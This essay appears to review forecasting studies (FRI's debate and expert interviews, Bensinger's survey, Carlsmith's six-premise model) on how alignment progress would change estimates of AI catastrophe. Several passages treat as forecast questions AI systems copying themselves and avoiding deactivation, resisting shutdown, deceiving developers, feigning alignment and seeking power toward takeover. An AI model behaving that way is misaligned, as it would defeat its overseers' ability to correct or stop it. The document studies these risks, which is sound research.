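The concerned group found the pause about as reassuring as the model that never describes violence, but thought the pause was half as likely. The other policies would have lowered their median estimate only to between 17% and 21%. Required testing had no value of information for the median person in either group, even though the groups disagreed widely about whether it would happen. An alignment solution had a much larger effect than any of these policies, but part of the difference may come from what people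 inferred from each event, since a government might pass a strict law because something alarming had happened.

The two questions about Muehlhauser's list are a useful check on the quality of the forecasts. The second event should be less likely than the first, because formally implementing five ideas is harder than being in the process of implementing four. The concerned group's median fell, as it should, from 65% to 36%, but the sceptics' median rose from 15% to 50%, even though they had spent more time thinking about the subject. Regulators were starting to respond to GPT-4 during those weeks, which could account for some of the rise.

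The study also includes a small test of whether people can predict their own updates. During the project, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the reaction of governments or the public. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in capabilities research seemed more achievable than before. However, the group had not expected signs of public attention to reassure them. Their median estimate would be 25% if at least 15% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem in a 2030 poll, and 20.5% if fewer did.

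Rosenberg and colleagues note that participants' expectations about policy seem inconsistent with how they actually updated. The example suggests that people may respond more strongly to a development they see happen than to one they imagine for ten minutes, though it involves only three people, and the events of spring 2023 were not the ones in the questions.

### A finding that would bring the groups closer

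Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions whose answers would reduce the disagreement. They paired each sceptic with each concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how far apart the two people in each pair should expect to be after learning a question's answer. The measure, which they call value of discrimination, is positive if the two would disagree less and negative if they would disagree more.

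The best question they found was about self-copying models. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. In the hour-long version, participants forecast whether ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". The evaluators would have to show this in real conditions or in a close simulation. Across both versions, the question was the most effective at reducing disagreement for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next-best question was the most effective for seven.

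The last condition is ambiguous. A LessWrong commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study wondered whether a system would meet it if surviving copies started new ones when someone deactivated one of them, or whether the system would have to break into secured private computing clusters. The commenter thought such a break-in would take a team of human engineers. Forecasters who read the condition differently could give very different probabilities without disagreeing about AI.

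The pair in the middle of the ranking were Blake, a sceptic who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the dangerous capabilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If they didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the capabilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a single probability of about 22%, and calculated that the pair should expect the answer to reduce their disagreement by 5.35%, or 1.2 points.

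They measured disagreement with KL divergence, which they also used for VOI, and then applied the percentage to the gap. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point, or 4.6%. On either calculation, the best shared question would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

Even this small reduction depends on combining Yael's probabilities with Blake's, since Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely. Using Yael's forecasts alone, the gap after the answer would still be 22.7 points on average, because a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent can't expect their own estimate to fall. The groups would come closer mainly if years passed without such a finding and the concerned group became less worried. Sceptics would become much more worried if evaluators did find these capabilities, but their median probability for that was only 1%.

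Concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others would have been reassured that evaluations were good enough to catch the problem, or thought that the finding would prompt governments to act. The group's median estimate if the finding occurred was 25%, the same as its initial median, partly because these views offset each other.

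The questions about alignment milestones, by contrast, were expected to widen the gap. Reaching any of the milestones would bring the groups closer, but neither side thought that was likely. The question expected to widen the gap most was whether the named researchers would become less worried. Its middle pair were Riley, who put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, a sceptic who put it at 0.0000001% and wouldn't update on either answer. If the researchers became less worried, the gap between the two would halve, but Riley gave this a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, which combine to about 5%. The researchers were more likely to stay worried, which would raise Riley's estimate to 33.8%, so Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the disagreement would grow by about 10%. The questions about an alignment solution and the model that never describes violence were also expected to widen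 the gap for their middle pairs, by about 2% and 1%.

### Why no single question explained more

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that questions about 2030 may come too early to be informative about 2100. Their only longer-range question, whether world output in some year up to 2070 would exceed its previous record by more than 15%, gives this some support. Its median POM VOI for the concerned group was 8.93%, more than three times that of the group's best question for 2030. But the group also gave such growth a 43% chance, so the later date is probably not the only reason for the high score.

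The growth question also shows how people can agree that an event matters and disagree about why. Across both groups, ten participants would have become more worried if such growth occurred, eight would have become less worried, and four wouldn't have changed their estimates. Some thought it would suggest that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would suggest that dangerous AI was coming.

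Another explanation is that the participants failed to find the best questions. The measure can produce high scores. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove about 99% of their disagreement. The researchers found no question like this in the actual debate, where the groups usually disagreed about both what would happen and what it would mean.

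Group medians also do not show how much individuals expected to learn, because different people had different cruxes. The median person's own best question scored 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among sceptics, compared with only 2.43% and 1.15% for the best single question for each group as a whole. FRI also did not ask how people would respond to several events together. Someone might update far more if researchers announced an alignment solution, the named experts became less worried and years of evaluations found nothing dangerous. But these events are probably correlated, so adding up the separate updates would count some of the same evidence twice.

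Participants may also have imagined different things when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. A worried person might picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a laboratory result that only technically meets the definition. Their conditional forecasts would then be far apart, even though both might react the same way to any particular event. An alignment solution is similarly open to interpretation. A sceptic could have imagined an elegant proof with little effect on real systems, while a worried participant could have imagined a solution that ended the problem.

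The exact numbers may not be reliable, because thinking for longer sometimes reversed the direction of an update. One question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second more serious than the first. After ten minutes, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%. After an hour, it was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. With about ten people in each group, most of the questions' rankings could also be due to chance, although the high rankings of the alignment solution and the researchers' change of mind held up better than most. The concerned participants agreed that a solution would lower the risk, so a reversal on that question is unlikely, but an hour's thought could easily have moved the median from 2% to several times that.

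## Interviews that asked experts what would change their minds

The low scores in the debate might only mean that the participants hadn't found the right questions. In a second project, from May 2022 to October 2023, FRI looked for better questions by interviewing experts individually about what would change their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues published the results in August 2024. Most of the experts mentioned alignment, but the surveys that followed tested only two alignment milestones, one of which came from a public forecasting site.

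### From an interview to a score

FRI interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. It found the experts through its funder, its own contacts and referrals. It planned to include both worried and unworried experts, but 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. FRI included the superforecasters partly to make up for this imbalance.

Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee estimated the risk, then suggested events that might happen by about 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. They chose the best of these events and said what their estimate would be if it happened. They repeated this for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, forming a path of increasingly strong warnings. McCaslin and colleagues call such a path, with its probabilities, a conditional tree. The interviewee had to think each event at least 10% likely. FRI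 offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

Under these instructions, the interviews were unlikely to cover good news from alignment research. Interviewers usually asked for signs of rising risk and asked about reassuring events only occasionally, for example when someone's estimate was already very high. The 10% minimum would also have excluded the debate's alignment solution, which the median participant on each side thought only 5% likely.

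Fifteen of the 21 experts named something directly related to alignment as one of the best warning signs. Because of how the interviewers phrased the question, these answers mostly reflect what the experts feared. Some thought there might be compelling evidence that powerful misaligned systems existed. Others worried that research agendas would fail or that developers would ignore safety. Ten experts named concrete harms, such as accidents that kill people or AI systems that manipulate them.

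On average, the events multiplied the interviewees' estimates by 1.89, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1.3 to 2. That average would raise an estimate of 20% to about 38%, a fairly modest rise for events that people had picked because they would be so alarming. The interviewers didn't ask how likely each event was, which McCaslin and colleagues later regretted, so nobody can calculate a value of information from the interviews alone.

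The interviewees were also judging their own ideas. When a group of experts later rated a selection of the questions, the average relative risk was only 1.2 for questions about 2030 and 1.8 for questions about later dates. For every question, at least one rater expected to learn little or nothing from it.

FRI's writers turned the suggestions into 75 questions, some of them unfinished. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each. Five colleagues and collaborators familiar with the concerned experts' views stood in for those experts at this stage. The main survey in July 2023 included eleven of the interview questions and two popular questions from forecasting sites.

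The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these 13 questions. Eleven experts, who had less time, each answered three or six of them, chosen at random, so only four to six experts rated each question. Seven of the superforecasters later rated ten more questions, including the one about an alignment announcement by OpenAI.

All eight superforecasters had already taken part in the debate, on the sceptical side. The experts overlapped substantially with the concerned group, according to a comment by the Forecasting Research Institute on its own post about the study. Because of this overlap, the second study does not independently confirm the first where the two agree. In the main survey, the experts' average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 16.8%, and the superforecasters' was 0.25%.

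### Four milestones that dropped out

The interviews produced several alignment research milestones that did not appear in the full survey. Their wording shows how much an idea can change when someone rewrites it as a question with fixed rules.

One expert suggested a "great technical alignment feat" by 2027, such as a clever approach that avoided the alignment problem or a great feat of interpretability on large language models. FRI's version of the question could resolve positively in either of two ways. The first required a system that matched the best 2023 results on at least one of three standard benchmarks and was built with a method that a panel of alignment researchers considered free of substantial alignment problems, even if scaled up. The second required Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, or a panel he chose, to judge that interpretability had progressed at or above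 the 80th percentile of expectations. If those expectations were well calibrated, that would happen about one time in five. The question could therefore resolve positively if interpretability research had gone well without achieving a great feat.

Another suggestion for 2027 was major progress in interpretability. The expert imagined researchers being able to follow a large system's decision process "in a meaningful way" and having more ways to change it. FRI required any two of the following:

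- Tools can meaningfully interpret the largest public language models, according to a panel of interpretability experts or a test that they set.
- A paper claiming to interpret a leading language model wins an outstanding paper award at one of three major machine learning conferences.
- Researchers show that they can edit the internals of the largest public model in a way that reliably changes its behaviour on a task chosen beforehand.

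A prize-winning paper and a successful edit would be enough, so the question could resolve positively even if nobody could follow a model's decisions.

A third expert wanted to hear from the leaders of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that interpretability had achieved a "90th percentile outcome". FRI's version was a poll of those leaders in 2035, asking whether progress had reached the 90th percentile of what they had expected in 2022. This wording more or less fixes the milestone's probability at 10%, the minimum interviewers had asked for. It also relies on the leaders remembering accurately what they expected thirteen years earlier.

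The last of the four came from an expert who worried that the research agendas of 2022 would make "minimal progress" on alignment. FRI proposed a 2030 survey asking the leaders of six alignment organisations, including Anthropic and Redwood Research, how much alignment research since 2022 had reduced the chance that someone builds unaligned transformative AI before 2100. The question resolves positively, indicating minimal progress, if their median answer is 10% or less and none of the organisations has won an outstanding paper award.

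The leaders would be judging their own field, and it is unclear whether 10% means a tenth of the original risk or ten percentage points. If the chance of unaligned AI had been 50%, the first would bring it to 45% and the second to 40%.

FRI released the one-minute forecasts as a separate data file, and McCaslin and colleagues' report gives no ratings for these four milestones. The milestones' absence from the main survey is weak evidence of how informative experts would have found them, because the stand-ins who helped choose the questions predicted the experts' views poorly. For questions about 2030, the stand-ins' rankings tended to be the reverse of the experts'. FRI had included one question chosen at random from those that both the stand-ins and the superforecasters ranked in the bottom half, and the experts gave it the second-highest score for 2030. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge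 that many of the discarded questions might have done better than the average question they kept.

### An aligned AGI, or no AGI

The table below gives the ratings for the questions most closely related to alignment and for the two questions about concrete harm that the superforecasters rated highest. All figures are means, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other, as one person's would be. Experts did not rate the last two questions.

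| Event | By | Experts: chance | Experts: relative risk | Experts: POM VOI | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: relative risk | Superforecasters: POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI | 2070 | 46% | 1.5 | 14.7% | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% |
| High AI spending, alignment looks hard, little political attention | 2070 | 19% | 4.2 | 10.2% | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 54% | 1.4 | 3.0% | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |
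| An AI deceives its developers or users | 2030 | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, travel or their money | 2030 | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% | 16% | 13 | 3.55% |
| AI causes over a million deaths and the response fails | 2050 | – | – | – | 6% | 23 | 6.34% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment | 2027 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.28% |

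"No aligned AGI" scored higher with the experts than any other question. It resolves positively unless some system passes the tests of ability and alignment mentioned earlier by 2070. The system must score at least 75% on each of 57 tests, in subjects from elementary mathematics to law, and average at least 90% across them. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. In a survey of leading safety researchers, the median respondent must be at least 75% confident that the system is aligned and isn't just pretending to be, and fewer than 10% of respondents may be less than 50% confident.

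The event thus covers very different futures: nobody builds a capable enough system, somebody builds a dangerous one, or somebody builds a safe one but can't convince the researchers.

The experts thought this event about as likely as not, and on average it would multiply their estimates by 1.5. For a single person with these average views, the existence of an aligned AGI would lower the estimate by roughly 40%, from 16.8% to about 10%. McCaslin and colleagues calculate a similar fall, to 0.6 times the initial estimate, if developers have not had to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050.

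Both drops are much smaller than the one in the debate, where an alignment solution lowered the concerned group's median from 25% to 2%. This may be because developers could apply a generally accepted solution to every powerful system, whereas a single aligned AGI might exist alongside unaligned ones.

Some of the experts must have expected to learn far more than these averages suggest. Treating the averages as one person's forecasts gives a POM VOI of about 5%, a third of the reported mean of 14.7%. Someone who started at 17%, gave an aligned AGI a 50% chance and thought it would remove all the risk would have a POM VOI of about 30%. A few experts with similar views would be enough to raise the mean to the reported level.

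The superforecasters thought catastrophe slightly less likely if there was no aligned AGI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have taken this as a sign that there was no AGI at all, which would leave less to worry about. The same arithmetic implies that the arrival of an aligned AGI would raise their average estimate by about a tenth, from 0.25% to 0.28%. If that explanation is right, learning that AGI exists would worry them slightly more than its alignment would reassure them.

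The wording therefore mixes progress in alignment with progress in AI generally, which could have affected the experts' answers too. If some of them thought that a world without AGI would be safe, their average relative risk of 1.5 understates how worried they would be by an unaligned AGI. A clearer question would have asked forecasters to suppose that AGI exists and say what difference it would make if it were aligned.

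The second question in the table comes closer to this, because it applies only once the world has spent $1 trillion on computing power for machine learning. Most members of a panel nominated by Open Philanthropy's 2022 leadership must then strongly agree that alignment looks difficult and that most economically useful systems would be dangerous. Members of Congress must also be giving AI safety much less attention than they gave Covid in 2021.

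The experts thought this only 19% likely, but it would have roughly quadrupled their estimates. The superforecasters thought it twice as likely, but it would have raised their estimates by less than a third. Even so, the question ranked first among the superforecasters' questions for later dates on the adjusted score that compares each answer with the same person's other answers. The difficulty of alignment may have mattered to them, although they may have been responding to the political half of the question.

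News that forecasters already expect may have little effect on their estimates. The experts put the chance of a deceptive AI system by 2030 at 66%, and its appearance would hardly have changed their estimates of catastrophe. The superforecasters thought such a system half as likely, and on average it would have tripled their estimates. The question could resolve positively if a leading laboratory reported that one of its best systems had behaved deceptively, even if no harm resulted.

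### An announcement from OpenAI

FRI took the other alignment milestone from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, to compare its interview questions with popular ones. In July 2023, OpenAI had set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within four years. The question was whether OpenAI would announce by 30 June 2027 that it had done so.

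OpenAI had said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community. But the question resolves positively if the company declares that it has met the goal, or that it has "very high confidence" that it has solved the core challenges. Forecasters were therefore judging a company's statement about its own work. That is weaker evidence than agreement among outside researchers, which the alignment solution in the debate required.

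The superforecasters gave this question a mean POM VOI of 0.28%. That was the highest score among the ten popular questions they rated, and higher than the scores of four of the thirteen interview questions. McCaslin and colleagues report only the score, which doesn't show whether an announcement would reassure or alarm the superforecasters. It could do either, because a company that says it can align superintelligence may also be close to building it.

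A score of 0.28% could mean that they thought an announcement would be important but unlikely. Someone who put the risk at 0.25%, gave the announcement a 2% chance and believed it would remove all the risk would score about 0.29%. With a 1% chance, the score would be 0.14%. The 218 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* put the chance at 1% in June 2026, two years after OpenAI disbanded the team working on those challenges.

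The question about mass deaths scored more than twenty times as high as the OpenAI announcement, and the question about people losing access to voting, travel or their money scored about thirteen times as high. The answer to the first question is yes only if AI systems kill more than a million people within a year without anyone in control of them intending it. A panel must then also find that the world's response has reduced the chance of a similar disaster over the next three years by less than a tenth.

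These ratios exaggerate the difference in importance, because for people with very low estimates the measure scores unlikely warnings higher than unlikely good news. A company's announcement also provides much less evidence than a disaster that kills a million people and is followed by a failed response. Such a disaster would show several things that sceptics doubt, including that AI can kill on a large scale and that people might not stop it.

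The experts would also have become more worried if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life. Will Aldred, commenting on FRI's post about the study, found this surprising, because such an event might push leaders to take the risk seriously. FRI replied that very few experts had rated the question, and that those who did might not have expected this kind of harm to provoke a useful response. It pointed out that the concerned group in the debate would have become less worried after a series of escalating AI disasters, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

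### Several warnings at once

In early 2024, FRI asked seven of the superforecasters about combinations of four warnings: the mass deaths, the loss of access to ordinary life, the power-seeking system, and a judgement by experts that someone could make, at relatively low cost, a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction.

The group's average estimate would be 10.7 times as high if all four happened, and would fall to 0.3 times its initial level if none did. By contrast, the median sceptic in the debate expected no fall from an alignment solution. But one person strongly affects the group's averages. That person's estimate had risen from 1% to 4.2% between the two surveys, and another's from 0.1% to 0.4%, while the other five hadn't changed theirs. The person at 4.2% accounted for nearly two thirds of the group's new average of 0.94%.

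The result still suggests that alignment research could reassure a sceptic indirectly. If the research succeeds, one visible consequence might be that developers never have to shut down a power-seeking system. A forecaster who ignores an announced solution might still respond to decades in which nothing went wrong, even without crediting the research.

FRI later invited the public to forecast the study's ultimate question and four of its indicators on Metaculus, but McCaslin and colleagues included no alignment milestone among the four. In October 2025, the 76 people who had answered *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), a question posted for the series, put the risk at 2%. This is eight times the superforecasters' average in the main survey and about an eighth of the experts'.

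### How far the ratings can be trusted

The ranking of the questions is very uncertain because there were so few raters. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions' mean scores in either group. Even the gap in the experts' ratings between "No aligned AGI" (14.7%) and the lowest-scoring question for later dates (0.25%) could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.64).

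The researchers also simulated new samples by repeatedly drawing from the answers they had. For the experts, "No aligned AGI" ranked first among the questions for later dates in 95% of these samples. That makes it unlikely that a single expert was responsible for its high rank, but the simulation can only reuse the answers of the six experts who rated it, and another six might have ranked it differently. By contrast, the superforecasters' top question for 2030 and their top question for later dates each ranked first because of one respondent.

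Comparisons between whole sets of questions were more robust. The superforecasters rated the interview questions about 2030 as nine times as informative, on average, as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not significant. The experts' scores averaged 5.9% for later questions and 0.63% for those about 2030 (p = 0.043), a difference that remained when the researchers left out any one question or person. This supports the suggestion from the debate that 2030 is too early to learn much about 2100, at least according to people who are already worried. The superforecasters' scores hardly differed between the two periods.

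The superforecasters rated most of the questions twice, in the one-minute round and again in the main survey, and their two sets of VOI judgements for the 2030 questions were almost uncorrelated (0.03). In the one-minute round, every superforecaster's answers implied that a question about whether deep learning revenue would keep doubling every two years had no value, but the same question ranked second in the main survey.

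Some of this instability is understandable. The participants had more time to think in the second round and may have learned something between rounds, and FRI had changed the wording of a few questions. One person's score for the question about pathogens fell from 43% to 1.2%, possibly because the first version was unfinished. But if twenty minutes of thought can completely reorder the questions, another hour might well reorder them again.

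For the later questions, the correlation was 0.99, probably largely because a single respondent's answers gave the question about mass deaths a very high score in both rounds. One pair of extreme answers can produce a correlation close to 1 even if everything else is noise. For the questions that scored below 1%, including "No aligned AGI", the correlations were only between 0.1 and 0.4. The superforecasters' mean score for "No aligned AGI" was low in both rounds, falling from 0.71% to 0.37%, but its exact rank among the other low scores means little.

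The forecasts behind the scores were also more stable for later dates. The superforecasters' estimates of how likely extinction would be if an event happened had a correlation of 0.92 between rounds for the later questions, compared with 0.2 for those about 2030. Their estimates of how likely the events were had a correlation of 0.5 for the later questions and 0.37 for those about 2030.

McCaslin and colleagues report that many first answers were also inconsistent, because they implied more risk from one event than the forecaster's overall estimate allowed. For example, a forecaster might put the risk of extinction at 0.25%, give a warning a 40% chance of occurring, and say it would raise their estimate to 2%. Scenarios with the warning would then contribute a risk of 0.8%, more than three times the forecaster's total.

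FRI had people revise such inconsistent answers, but making them consistent doesn't show which number was wrong. If the person keeps their overall estimate at 0.25%, they could either lower the probability of the warning to just under 12.5% or lower their estimate after the warning to just under 0.625%. The first correction gives a POM VOI of about 30%, and the second about 13%.

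## Surveys and step-by-step risk models

FRI asked its participants to imagine a milestone and say how their forecasts would change. Less direct methods can also show how much people think success in alignment would matter. Researchers can ask survey respondents how much of the risk comes from a particular cause, such as too little safety research. And when someone has estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of several premises, anyone can change the probability of the premise about alignment and see how far the total falls.

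### How much risk people blame on missing research

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. The recipients included staff at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, and people who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four of them (about 38%) replied.

Both questions asked for the probability that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the research question, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and in the misalignment question, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

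Bensinger explained that the research question compares our future with the future of a very similar world that puts a huge effort into technical safety. For example, respondents could imagine ten thousand top researchers, run as brain emulations, working on the problem for 200 subjective years before AGI arrives. The question is therefore purely causal, unlike FRI's conditional forecasts.

The median answers were 20% for the research question and 30% for the misalignment question. The means were about 30% and 40%.

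The difference between a respondent's two answers is the minimum misalignment risk they think research can't prevent. One respondent gave a 20% chance of a loss that research could have prevented and a 90% chance of a loss from misalignment. Even if all the preventable losses were cases of misalignment, they would account for only 20 of the 90 percentage points, and the other 70 would remain despite the research. The same subtraction works for means, so respondents thought, on average, that at least 10 percentage points of risk, about a quarter of the total from misalignment, would remain after an enormous research effort. It doesn't work for medians, because the two medians may come from different people.

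The true figure could be much higher than the minimum, because the research question also covers losses unrelated to misalignment. At least five respondents gave a higher probability for the research question than for the other. One of them, who answered 10% for the research question and 5% for the other, thought that a massive research effort might also fix coordination failures, perhaps including those that could lead to nuclear war.

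Respondents' comments help explain why research might not be enough. One who answered 26% and 66% suggested that whoever builds powerful AI might apply a solution badly or not at all, that aligned systems might always be less capable and so lose out to competitors, or that the problem might have no solution. The respondent who answered 20% and 90% thought technical research was necessary but the world also needed a major effort on many other things. Without disputing that alignment matters, both doubted that research alone would produce aligned AI.

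But some of the gap comes from the wording. One respondent, who answered 10% to the research question and 50% to the misalignment question, pointed out that the misalignment question could include futures in which AI never becomes capable enough to deliver what people want. On a narrower reading, this respondent would have answered about 15%, which cuts the gap from 40 points to five. Another respondent thought that a world willing to stop and do so much research would also be willing to give up some competitiveness for safety, and that this patience would remove most of the risk. That respondent's answer to the research question therefore partly reflects the expected effect of patience.

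The overall estimates also depend heavily on who replied. MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% on the misalignment question. Without them and the people who gave no affiliation, the mean was about 28%. Another survey from around the same time, with 75 respondents, found a median of only 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though its definition also included misuse. Only one of its respondents was known to work at MIRI, compared with at least five of Bensinger's. The second survey also offered fourteen answer options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

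### Whether researchers want more alignment research

Later surveys have asked about progress in alignment and about priorities, but not about how much solving alignment would reduce the risk. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Their most common response to a statement that the research was on track to succeed before AGI was "somewhat disagree". This is consistent with the low probability that both sides of FRI's debate assigned to alignment being solved.

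In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Yet they leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, with a mean of −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The mean for takeovers by people using AI, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, was +0.78.

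When respondents could name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. Advocacy, policy and US-China relations all ranked near the top.

The leaders may still have thought alignment success would be important. The question was about extra resources, and someone can think a problem is vital but already gets a larger share of money and people than other problems. Respondents may also have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one risk meant less for another. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. In memos for the event, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going and whether getting AI systems to do the research was a real plan.

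The sample was also selective. One critic complained that the organisers invited people with broadly similar views and recommended memos arguing for more attention to takeovers by people. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent.

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, has estimated more directly how the risk depends on effort. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most ambitious plan and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. The relative risk is about 0.09, close to the 0.08 that the concerned group in FRI's debate implied for an alignment solution.

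But the 7% assumes political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety, not just good research, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The same article reports that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, thinks safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies won't make it without regulation. Like several of Bensinger's respondents, Russell separates finding a solution from getting developers to use it.

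### Carlsmith's six premises

Models that multiply the probabilities of successive premises show in more detail where alignment enters the argument. The best-known comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

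The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

The forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters estimate the probabilities of the same premises. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, worked alone. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined them, and the final updates were made in May 2023. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true, and the superforecasters' figures are medians.

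| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's original estimate | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
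| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | about 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were much less worried overall than Carlsmith, even though in May 2023 they thought it more likely that alignment would be difficult. Multiplying their probabilities for the first three premises gives a 42% chance that people have the ability and the incentive to build APS systems and that aligned ones are much harder to make. Carlsmith's probabilities give 21%.

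Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree about the later premises. If the first three premises are true, Carlsmith's remaining figures imply about a 25% chance of existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' imply 0.5%. The superforecasters presumably expected people to notice dangerous systems, avoid deploying them or stop them before the damage became permanent. The sceptics in FRI's debate likewise relied on ordinary testing and guardrails.

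Carlsmith's 65% estimate for a trillion dollars of damage also takes into account reasons for hope: early warnings that prompt people to respond, limits on what the systems can do, and developers' strong interest in avoiding such expensive mistakes. But Carlsmith was pessimistic about international coordination and expected less responsible developers to put pressure on the others. A method that makes a system safer but slower or more expensive would put careful developers at a disadvantage.

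Part of the difference is ethical, because the last premise depends on how much value a future without human control could have. Carlsmith thought this was as much a philosophical question as a forecasting one. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for this premise with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### Why the group's figures multiply to 0.2%

The superforecasters' overall estimate in May 2023 was five times the product of their median probabilities for the premises. The group may still have been consistent, because a product of medians can differ greatly from the median of each person's product. Suppose three people rate two premises. Ann gives them 100% and 1%, Ben gives them 1% and 100%, and Cat gives both 1%. The median for each premise is 1%, so the product of the medians is 0.01%. But the three people's products are 1%, 1% and 0.01%,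 which have a median of 1%.

In September 2022, the gap went the other way: the product of the medians was 0.9%, while the median overall estimate was 0.3%. The two figures in each column are therefore different summaries of a group with very mixed views. Individual overall estimates that September ranged from zero to 15%, and one reviewer wrote "20% or around 0%".

People's overall estimates also sometimes conflict with the probabilities they give the premises. Most of the September reviewers gave a total close to the product of those probabilities, but one gave 15% when the product was 0.4%, and another gave 5% when it was 0.007%. Each total was identical to that reviewer's answer for the loss of human power. These two reviewers may have misunderstood one of the questions, or they may not have thought the product captured their view.

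Carlsmith warned that, with this method, people asked to assume the earlier premises are true may not fully adjust their estimate of the next one, and so may treat the premises as less connected than they are. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra step lowers the total. Bensinger, who thought 5% was far too low, suspected this sort of error.

As a partial check, Carlsmith also condensed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is about 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. But Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference.

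The superforecasters were also asked more directly about the risk. They gave a 6% chance that loss of control of AGI would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. They gave a 40% chance that it will exist by then, which implies a risk of at least 2.4%, well above their 1% estimate for 2070. Either the later deadline or the smaller number of steps could explain the difference.

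Carlsmith's overall estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind, and combining low or high values for every premise gave a range of 0.1% to 40%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10% without publishing new figures for the premises, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from alignment. If all of it did, the probability that alignment is difficult would have had to rise from 40% to at least 78%.

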